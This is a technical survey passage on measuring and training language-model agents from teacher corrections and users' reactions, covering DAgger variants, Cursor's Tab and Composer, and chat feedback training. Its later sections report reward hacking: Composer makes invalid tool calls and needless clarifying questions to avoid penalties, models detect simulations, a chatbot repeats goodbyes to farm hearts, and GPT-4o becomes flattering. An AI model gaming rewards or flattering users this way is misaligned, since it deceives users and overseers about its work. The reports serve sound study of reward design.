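The distinction between stops that people start and stops that the agent starts also applies to language-model agents. Engineers can change how readily an agent asks for help, much as they can set a budget for a robot-gated system. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a change in that training could alter the number of questions without making Claude better at the work. In Anthropic's study, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access, which a better model would still need. Stops by an automatic safety check should have their own row, because neither the user nor the agent started them.

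Engineers can also measure a language-model agent's success rates with and without help. Autonomous success is easier to measure than with a robot, because engineers can restore the original files and run the same task again. But users often explain what they want bit by bit, so a fair test without help needs a complete written request. Otherwise, the agent may fail because nobody told it about a later requirement.

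Without this separation, an agent's success rate includes work its user did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its agents' successes on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help.

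Engineers can keep the user's behaviour fairly constant by simulating the user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions and had a language model play the original user, with instructions about what that person wanted and when they would speak up. It counted each explicit correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks with a weighted count of 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with 2.17.

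Across seven models, the correlation between success and the number of corrections was −0.92. This supports using the number of corrections as a measure when the user's behaviour is held steady, although seven models is a small sample. The simulated user can't interrupt mid-turn or edit files, so the test omits two of the main ways people help.

Combining success and human effort into one score is less helpful. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, also replay real sessions with a simulated user, and calculate

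score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where s is the share of goals the agent meets. n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users send after the opening request. Suppose the real user sent three. An agent that meets every goal after four messages scores 4/5, or 0.8. An agent that meets 60% of the goals after one message scores 0.6 × 4/2, or 1.2. Like return on human effort, the score can favour the agent that achieves less. Kim and colleagues also found that the best of five models depended on how users specified and developed their requests, so an average over all users can hide differences that matter to a particular company.

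Exposure is harder to measure for language-model agents than for robots, because the amount of work in a turn or an action varies. Hours are a better unit, but a report must state whether it means agent hours or human hours. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If each agent needs help once an hour, a person running three agents has to respond every 20 minutes on average.

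The intervention share works for web agents, whose clicks resemble a person's, but not for coding agents. One sentence from a user can replace 50 actions, and the log doesn't record the time the user spends reading code as steps. Human minutes per task is the closest equivalent for coding agents, although engineers may need to sample it with timers or surveys.

Reviewing work that nobody interrupted matters even more for coding agents than for robots. Reviewers can do part of this weeks later by counting how many accepted tasks needed repair.

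### A report for an imagined coding agent

The table compares two versions of an invented coding agent, each used by the same team for 200 similar tasks. A correction here means an interruption to correct the agent, a corrective message or edit, or a refused permission.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | | |
| Tasks | 200 | 200 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 600 |
| Agent actions | 10,000 | 12,000 |
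| Agent working hours | 100 | 120 |
| **Stops and corrections by people** | | |
| All interruptions | 50 | 48 |
| Interruptions to correct the agent | 20 | 20 |
| Corrective messages between turns | 300 | 120 |
| Corrective edits | 60 | 40 |
| Refused permissions | 40 of 600 | 10 of 150 |
| **Other stops** | | |
| Questions from the agent | 60 | 90 |
| Stops by an automatic safety check | 2 | 5 |
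| **Rates** | | |
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 8 |
| Corrections per task | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| Corrections per agent hour | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Human minutes per task | 20 | 14 |
| **Results** | | |
| Aided success | 170 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Autonomous success, separate test | 45 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Accepted tasks needing repair within 30 days | 17 of 170 | 18 of 180 |

The new version of the agent did the work in fewer turns, so interruptions per 100 turns rose by 60% even though people interrupted about as often in total. Refusals fell by three quarters only because the agent asked for permission less often. Users still refused about 7% of its requests.

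Corrections per task fell by more than half. Some of that drop may have come because the agent asked more questions, since a good question can prevent a mistake the user would otherwise have to correct. But the new version also succeeded more often without help, and the share of accepted tasks that later needed repair stayed at 10%. If 50 of the 180 accepted tasks had needed repair, the team would have reason to suspect that users were correcting less because they were checking less.

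## Training language-model agents on a teacher's corrections

Users of coding agents often correct them, but few published training methods copy what those users do. Most instead get corrections from a teacher, a stronger language model that does the operator's job.

The usual way to train a small model as an agent is behavioural cloning, in which the small model (the student) learns to reproduce the turns of a larger one (the teacher). As with robots, the student's mistakes lead it into situations that its training data doesn't cover. A language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, since each action depends on the whole history.

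In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift by converting the histories of students and their teacher into numerical vectors and comparing the two sets at every turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that, even though the students had already trained on that teacher's runs.

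### A handover at a random turn

The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose is a partly on-policy run, in which the student produces the beginning and the teacher produces the rest:

1. The student starts work on a software bug, with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
2. The system picks a turn between 0 and 30 at random. At that turn the teacher takes over and works until the run ends. It sees the student's history, and nothing tells it that another model wrote those turns.
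3. The system runs the project's tests and discards the run if any test fails. It also discards runs that the student finished before the handover, and runs that got stuck in a loop, such as taking the same action three times in a row.
4. The student trains on the teacher's turns in the runs that remain.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The teacher then found it, wrote and tested a fix, and solved the task.

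Let k be the teacher's first turn and T the last turn of the run. Let h_t be the history before turn t, and a_t what the teacher wrote at that turn, including its reasoning and its command. The loss for one run is

L = −Σ log π(a_t | h_t), summed over t = k, …, T.

The student's own turns and the tool outputs are part of h_t, so they influence the prediction, but they add nothing to the loss. The student therefore learns how to continue after a bad start without being trained to produce the bad start itself. HG-DAgger selects its data the same way, keeping only the stretches that the operator drove.

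The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. The table covers a 32-billion-parameter student whose teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the student's initial training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |
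| The same mixture, with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, with looping runs left in | 36.4% |

The student solved 20 more tasks out of 500 when corrected runs replaced a third of the complete runs in its training data. Both training sets contained about 3,000 runs. Lauffer and colleagues report a relative improvement over plain imitation of 13% for this student and 14% for one with 7 billion parameters.

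Including the student's turns in the loss removed nearly all the benefit for the larger student but made no difference to the smaller one. The loop filter removed fewer than 4% of the larger student's runs, all of which had passed the tests, yet leaving them in lowered that student's performance by 3.6 percentage points. An agent can get stuck in a loop and still end up with a correct fix, so a run that passes the tests can still be a bad training example.

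Lauffer and colleagues accept that their method loses DAgger's guarantee, which depends on labels in the states the student itself reaches. In their method, the teacher's actions determine which states come after the handover. In exchange, every run is completed and can be scored with tests. DAgger's labels are harder to test because nobody sees what the labeled actions would have led to. Training also takes less compute, because the teacher's turns in a run share one history and the model can process them together.

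Another weakness is that the student's half of the data goes out of date as the student learns. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new runs between rounds of training.

### Taking turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, the system chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether to carry out the teacher's action or the student's. The teacher proposes an action at every turn, even when the system carries out the student's, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's action.

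When the student's action is carried out, the teacher's action serves only as a label. Human pilots gave poor labels because they relied on the feel of the controls, but a language model doesn't, so the problem largely disappears. Labeling would still take people too long. Li and colleagues collected 512 runs in each of five rounds. At 40 turns a run, that is about 100,000 labels, which would take a person more than 800 hours at 30 seconds each.

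In round i, the probability that the teacher acts is

β_i = max(0.6, 1 − 0.2(i − 1)),

which gives 100%, 80%, and then 60% for the last three rounds. Even at the end, the chance that the student takes five given turns in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This keeps a weak student from ruining a run early on. But DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert's share shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule either.

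Li and colleagues compared several methods on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run. In reinforcement learning, the student earns a reward when its finished work passes the tests. In on-policy distillation, the student completes a run alone, and training moves its probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) towards the teacher's. The method in the fifth row resembles that of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

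| Tasks solved | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student alternate | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement-learning result is a weak baseline because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others drew on more than 2,300. The imitation baseline is also at a disadvantage because it kept only 684 successful runs. But Li and colleagues compared the methods with equal amounts of data on 100 of the tasks. Alternation reached 26%, while imitation peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, so data quantity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

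### How long the teacher should stay

On-policy distillation trains on the student's own runs, as DAgger does, but it performed worse than both methods in which the teacher acts. *PIVOT* (2026) gives a likely reason. After an early error, the teacher may assign a high probability to a correction, but the rest of the recorded run still continues from the student's mistake. The student therefore gets some training signal toward the correction, but no example of what would have followed it.

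This suggests letting the teacher act for longer. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *MobileLLM-R2* on a small model made for phones, starting each version from the same 12,180 candidate runs. They measured accuracy on tool-calling tasks that take several turns.

| Teacher's contribution | Accuracy | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.25% | – |
| Probabilities for each of the student's tokens | 19.00% | 35.0 million |
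| One corrected turn at each state | 24.88% | 19.6 million |
| The rest of the run | 30.75% | 14.8 million |
| The rest of the run, kept only if it passed a check | 16.50% | 3.9 million |

The drop in the last row raises doubt about Lauffer and colleagues' method, which keeps only successful runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the loss of difficult recoveries, since only 37.2% of the teacher's continuations passed the filter. But filtering also cut the data to about a quarter of its size, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Lauffer and colleagues' filter discarded a smaller share of the data because their success rate was higher, at 62.3% on their main set of tasks. They didn't test training without the filter.

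A brief takeover by the teacher can also work. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents OLIVE, a method in which the student acts for five or ten turns, the teacher acts for at most five more, and the system keeps every run. The student produces new beginnings throughout training, so the data continues to reflect its current behavior. On a set of text-based household tasks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 19.4% to 40.0% with OLIVE, compared with 22.3% with on-policy distillation. On a harder set of science experiments, the student stayed at zero with distillation and reached 7.5% with OLIVE, about half the teacher's 15.6%.

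Fresh beginnings seem to matter most in long training. In another test on the science experiments, imitating a fixed set of teacher runs worked better than OLIVE for the first two passes through the data, but then stopped improving. After five passes, OLIVE led by 13%.

A teacher's corrections don't help if the student's mistakes mislead the teacher. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher continue a student's faulty reasoning after seeing progressively more of it. The share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher could still critique the reasoning fairly well, and between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even where its continuations nearly always failed. RLIF similarly relies on human operators being better at judging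 than at acting.

Lauffer and colleagues found a slight trend in the other direction. Students trained on handovers after turn 15 solved 32.6% of tasks, compared with 31.0% for those trained on handovers in the first few turns, a difference of only eight tasks. A teacher working on software can reread the files and rerun the tests, so it may recover more easily from a bad start. The filter would also have removed many of the runs in which the teacher was misled.

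### Models that correct themselves

A developer who already has the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The developer can instead give the same model extra information and use it as its own teacher.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics. After a model fails to solve a problem, the same model compares its attempt with a correct reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a single replacement. This is easier than solving the problem because the model only has to compare two texts. On 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, continuing from the wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time, and continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time. Continuing from replacements written without the reference solution succeeded 0.17% of the time.

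Yang and colleagues then tested which parts of a corrected solution the model should train on.

| Training data | Problems solved at least once, out of 235 | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error, and the replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including replacements that never led to a correct answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| The replacement alone | 162 | 2.87% |
| Steps before the error, the replacement and the rest of the solution | 111 | 2.31% |

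Leaving out the earlier steps hurts because the model may begin differently next time and never reach the point where the correction applies. Yang and colleagues suspect that including the later steps hurts because copying one complete solution narrows the range of solutions the model will try.

Lauffer and colleagues leave out the student's steps and train on everything after the handover, the reverse of InT on both counts. InT can train on the steps before the error because the model has checked them and found them sound, whereas a random handover may follow 29 wasted turns. The second difference may arise because the student writes the ending in InT, so it contains little that the student couldn't already produce, while a stronger teacher's ending shows a recovery the student couldn't have managed.

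InT prepares a model for ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the final gain comes from that later stage. Across four competition-level tests, the starting model averaged 25.1, compared with 32.0 after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9 with InT first. On one of the tests, IMO-AnswerBench, Yang and colleagues report a gain of nearly 14 points, but reinforcement learning alone gained almost 12. InT does make much better use of the reference solutions than training on them directly, which gave an average of 21.2 after reinforcement learning, worse than the starting model.

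Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a related technique for a commercial coding model. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely changes the reward for the whole run. Cursor therefore goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the nonexistent tool and more likely to choose a valid one. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards the teacher's for that turn only. This is done alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

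The hint supplies a label for one state, as DAgger's expert does. Nobody takes control and the run doesn't change, so the hint can't show what would have happened after the corrected action. Cursor used hints to correct coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but doesn't report how much they contributed to the finished model.

### Corrections from people

The most direct use of human corrections is in training an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), annotators replayed failed runs, some from anonymised production logs. They found the first important error and entered the right action with a short reason. They ignored later errors because most followed from the first. The corrected action became the training label for that step.

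This is labelling after the fact, which worked badly when Laskey and colleagues tried it with a robot arm. It should work better on a phone, where an annotator can study a still screen and a tap requires no sense of motion. But each label covers only one step, so the developers also used a teacher model to produce examples of recovery. The teacher scores every step of a live run. If the scores stay low for several steps, it takes over for a limited stretch and then returns control. The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on Xiaomi's own test with real phones, but that figure reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the corrections helped.

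Guo and colleagues collected recordings of people taking over live. The 400 web sessions contain more than 4,200 actions by people and agents, and in some of them the user took over completely. They used the recordings to train models that predict when a person will intervene. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful, but the agents didn't learn to copy what people did after stepping in. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) stores an expert's interventions as written guidance that a web agent can look up later, without retraining. Companies also train on users' reactions, but they use them as rewards rather than as actions to copy.

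Since HG-DAgger, robotics researchers have trained robots on the actions people took during live takeovers and then tested the robots alone. No one appears to have published the same experiment with a computer-use agent. Lauffer and colleagues say that human experts could replace their teacher model. One obstacle is that some users intervene because of preferences they haven't stated. Different operators of a robot usually want the same thing, but a correction that reflects one computer user's taste may mislead the agent about what the next user wants.

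### Random, scheduled and judged takeovers

A robot's operator takes over because something looks wrong, so the number of takeovers depends at least partly on the robot's behavior. In many methods for training language-model agents, the number of corrections does not depend on the agent's behavior.

| Method | Who corrects | What decides the moment |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy expert corrections | Stronger model | A random turn |
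| Alternating turns | Stronger model | A coin toss, weighted by a schedule |
| OLIVE | Stronger model | A fixed turn |
| InT | The same model, with a reference solution | The first error it finds |
| Composer 2.5 | The same model, with a hint | A turn chosen for improvement |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0, replayed runs | Person | The first important error |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0, live runs | Stronger model | Several low scores in a row |

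When the switch is random, the number of takeovers doesn't measure the student's reliability, because the teacher takes over in every run that lasts until the chosen turn. If handovers were spread evenly over the first 30 turns, a student that always worked for 20 turns would lose control in about two thirds of its runs. A student that gave up after ten turns with a useless fix would lose control in about a third, and so would look more reliable. The teacher's share under Li and colleagues' schedule is just as uninformative, since it falls from 100% to 60% even if the student learns nothing.

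A count of judged mistakes can be informative only if the judge is free to find none. In *PivotOPD* (2026), a teacher reads each run and its outcome, then chooses up to a set number of turns where the student may have gone wrong. In 77.8% of failed runs on the household tasks, at least one chosen turn was within one turn of the labelled mistake, at least twice the rate for random choices. The choices are useful for deciding where to place corrections, but some of the chosen turns contain no mistake, and the limit caps the count however badly the run went. InT examines only failed attempts and corrects the first error in each, so its count adds little information beyond the failure rate.

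The live takeovers in Xiaomi's system most resemble a human operator's. If the teacher and its threshold stay the same, a falling number of takeovers suggests that the student is doing better. The teacher is a model, so it doesn't get tired or learn to trust the student as a person might. But it can still miss errors, and a student could learn to make the kind it misses. The 73% to 81% figure for the critic is the share of its warnings that were valid, and doesn't measure how many mistakes it missed.

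Random handovers are useful for measurement because their timing doesn't depend on how the run is going. Engineers could group runs by the turn chosen for the handover and compare the groups' success rates. If 70% succeed when the teacher is due to take over at turn 5 and 50% when it is due at turn 25, the student's extra 20 turns lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. For a fair comparison, engineers would have to include the runs that ended before the handover, which Lauffer and colleagues discard from training. This calculation doesn't work with an operator's log, because operators tend to step in when a run is already going badly.

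## Rewarding and scoring language-model agents by users' reactions

A company whose agent has many users can train it on their reactions without having it imitate their actions. This is the closest counterpart to RLIF, which penalises a robot's last action before each takeover. Here, the signal is a rejected suggestion or an annoyed reply instead of a takeover, and a program converts it into a reward that the model is trained to maximise.

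### When a suggestion is worth making

The simplest example is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day, and the user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with these rewards:

- 0.75 for an accepted suggestion
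- −0.25 for a rejected suggestion
- 0 for making no suggestion.

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Withholding a suggestion therefore gives a higher expected reward than showing it when its chance of acceptance is below 25%. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at any value t. The reward that Cursor uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

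Without the positive reward, the model would do best by suggesting nothing. Under RLIF's scheme, everything except the bad reaction earns 0, so a suggestion would earn −0.25(1 − p) on average, which is never above zero.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. A model can raise its acceptance rate by being too cautious, so the number of accepted suggestions matters too. If the 28% is a relative increase, that number rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

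### Training Composer on live use

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns mainly in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, with extra ones for coding style and communication. A simulation can reproduce the user's computer fairly well, but it is much harder to reproduce the user. In 2026, Cursor therefore began to train Composer on live use as well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of five steps:

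1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

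The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data is on-policy or nearly so, because the reactions come from users of the version being trained. Older data would increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor rewards or penalises its agent based on reactions such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor also uses such reactions to compare versions of the software around the model. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to interpret users' replies. A pasted error report counts as a sign of failure, and a request for the next feature counts as a sign that the last one worked.

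Cursor tested the live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two measures track the same kinds of user reactions that the training rewarded. They show that training changed these reactions as intended, which could happen without the code getting better.

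### Two ways to avoid bad reactions

Composer did find ways to avoid bad reactions without doing better work, and Jackson and colleagues report two of them.

Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not give it a negative reward.

Training can encourage a behaviour that its data left out, likely because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to one. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and an invalid call 5% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely, and the invalid calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

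In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking always remained advantageous. In Tab's scheme, withholding a suggestion stops being the better choice once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Without a fix, the share of Composer's responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain how.

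This second failure can raise the share of edits that persist. Suppose users make 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky. Edits persist for 90% of the easy requests the agent attempts, but only 40% of the risky ones. If the agent attempts every request, 80 of its 100 edits persist. If it asks a question instead of making an edit whenever a request is risky, 72 of its 80 edits persist, or 90%. The persistence rate rises by ten percentage points, but users get eight fewer edits worth keeping. Complaints would probably fall too, because the agent would write less bad code.

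### Whether users are harder to fool than a simulator

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to calculating the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and are less forgiving. Each attempt to cheat therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training setup.

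A model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, describes this weakness of simulations in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Jackson and colleagues state that their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Users can't correct a reward that leaves out their reactions. When Cursor discarded the examples with invalid calls, it also discarded any complaints about them. Cursor learned of the unnecessary questions through its monitoring rather than from a bad score.

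Users may also reward the trick itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using a reward based partly on a model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a heart. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The helpfulness figures come from a separate model trained on expert judgements.

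| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, before the user had finished the conversation. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart to begin with. Per million messages, the most strongly trained version received about 280 more hearts and sent about 20,800 more messages containing "bye".

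An A/B test that relies on the same kind of reaction may miss such a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to evaluate the update in A/B tests. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because the A/B results were good. Users found the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI thinks that training on the ratings was one of several changes that may have combined to cause the flattery.

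Both cases involve chatbots, and users are more likely to approve of a pleasant message than of a program that crashes. Programmers are probably harder to fool about faults that appear as soon as they run the code, but they are more likely to miss hidden ones. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, for example, security problems did not lead users to push back more often.

### Training on what users say next

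A written reply can be more informative than a heart reaction or a rejected edit, because it may explain what went wrong. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding agent on replies from senior software engineers at its company. The data covered 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response. A language model labelled each response by whether the user's next message showed approval, and used "neutral" for unclear cases. It separately recorded whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes criticise an assistant for doing what they asked.

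Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users tend to move on to their next request without comment.

To learn from these labels, the method compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. For a response made of tokens y_t in context x, it calculates

r = Σ [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

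The value r is positive if the response has become more likely than it was at the start. Let z be a running average of r, σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β a constant. Leaving aside constant weights, the loss is −σ(β(r − z)) for a response the user liked and −σ(−β(r − z)) for one they disliked. Training makes liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely, and the effect shrinks as r moves far from z. For neutral responses, training uses ordinary imitation.

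The model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% when it was trained to imitate all the responses. On the company's own software-engineering test, its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These figures use the best version from each training run, which inflates both methods' scores. But the coding tests don't depend on users' reactions, so they are better evidence than Cursor's A/B results that training on reactions can improve an agent's work.

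The team also tried keeping the imitation method but giving the disliked responses less weight. Leaving those responses out lowered the average score on three coding tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. This is probably because a response that a user rejects as a whole still contains many sound steps.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, try to find the parts of a response that caused the complaint. They show the model the user's next message, o, and recalculate the probability of each token in its earlier response. The training signal for token y_i is

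A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ].

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If a word in that sentence had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.2 after it, the word's signal is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, and training makes the word less likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of chat quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model gained more on chat quality but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The experiment used ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent's long runs.

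*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a score with a correction. A judge model reads what happens after each action and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. If the user's reply explains what the agent should have done, the judge also writes a short hint, which training uses much as Cursor used hints for Composer 2.5. With both, an agent shared by three simulated users took an average of 10.3 sessions to meet their preferences from the first reply, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone.

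That is fast, but the preferences were very simple. The simulated teacher wanted friendly comments and recognised them by phrases such as "well done!", and the teaching assistant rejected any grading report shorter than 100 tokens. An agent could satisfy both without becoming kinder or more thorough. Others without a large user base face the same difficulty. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's online training in which a language model scored code completions in place of users. The argument that real users are harder to fool doesn't apply to experiments without real users.

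Two other systems use corrections without turning them into a reward. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a code-completion model at Tencent to produce the code that programmers finally keep, whether they accepted, changed or replaced the model's suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. *TellOnce* (2026) stores users' corrections as written rules and leaves the model unchanged. Its evaluation freezes the rules and tests the agent on tasks where nobody corrects it, to see whether it applies what users have already told it.

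### What silence means and how late a reaction can come

RLIF assumes that an operator is watching the robot and will react within seconds, so it treats uninterrupted actions as good enough. Methods that learn from software users make quite different assumptions.

| Method | How it treats the absence of a complaint | When the reaction comes |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | The action was good enough | Within seconds |
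| Tab | A suggestion that the user doesn't accept was unwanted | Almost immediately |
| Composer, live training | An edit that stays in place was good | Usually within an hour |
| *The Verification Horizon* | No preference, but the model still imitates the response | In the next message |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | A response with no reply is left out | In the next message |
| Dong and colleagues | The code that remains is correct | When the user moves on to other code |

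Tab's assumption is the reverse of RLIF's, and it makes sense because accepting a suggestion takes a deliberate keystroke. But a programmer may ignore a good suggestion because they are typing something else. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts ignored suggestions separately from dismissed ones. In one experiment, Microsoft left the model unchanged but stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Someone looking only at dismissals could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the model.

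Users differ in how they react, as robot operators do. Cursor describes a study in which developers' acceptance of agents' code rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of additional experience, while junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab.

Treating silence as approval is riskiest when nobody has checked the work. Users may not complain because they gave up on the agent in frustration, or because they trusted it and never opened the file. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping conversations that have no follow-up, about 6,000 of the original 20,000. As a result, they learn nothing from users who left, satisfied or not.

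A late reaction is also harder to assign to a particular action. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, as in the RLIF example, an action 500 steps before the reaction would receive less than 1% of the penalty, and 500 steps is a plausible length for a long agent run. The Qwen Team instead applies the user's verdict to the whole response, so a mistake at the start gets the same label as the sound work around it.

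Waiting longer for a user's reaction can produce a more accurate judgment but slows down training. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits within a five-hour training cycle. By the time a bug appears three weeks later, more than a hundred cycles have passed. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user. They expect reactions to become rarer but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

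### Which signals to train on and which to hold back

A company that trains on a reaction needs a different measure to tell whether the work improved. The table suggests which signals to use for training coding agents and which to use for scoring them. "Evidence" means an experiment or a deployed system supports the suggestion, and "inference" means it follows from the arguments above but nobody cited here has tested it.

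| Signal | Suggested use | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected suggestions | Training | Evidence: Tab made fewer suggestions without a drop in the number accepted |
| Complaints and corrections in the next message | Training | Evidence: scores rose on separate coding tests |
| Edits that persist for an hour or so | Training, alongside other rewards | Weaker evidence: Cursor measured the benefit with the same kind of signal |
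| How often the agent edits, asks or withholds | Measurement | Evidence: monitoring of edits exposed Composer's unnecessary questions |
| Success on fixed tasks without help | Measurement | Evidence: these tests can show a gain without relying on users' reactions |
| Interruptions | Measurement | Inference |
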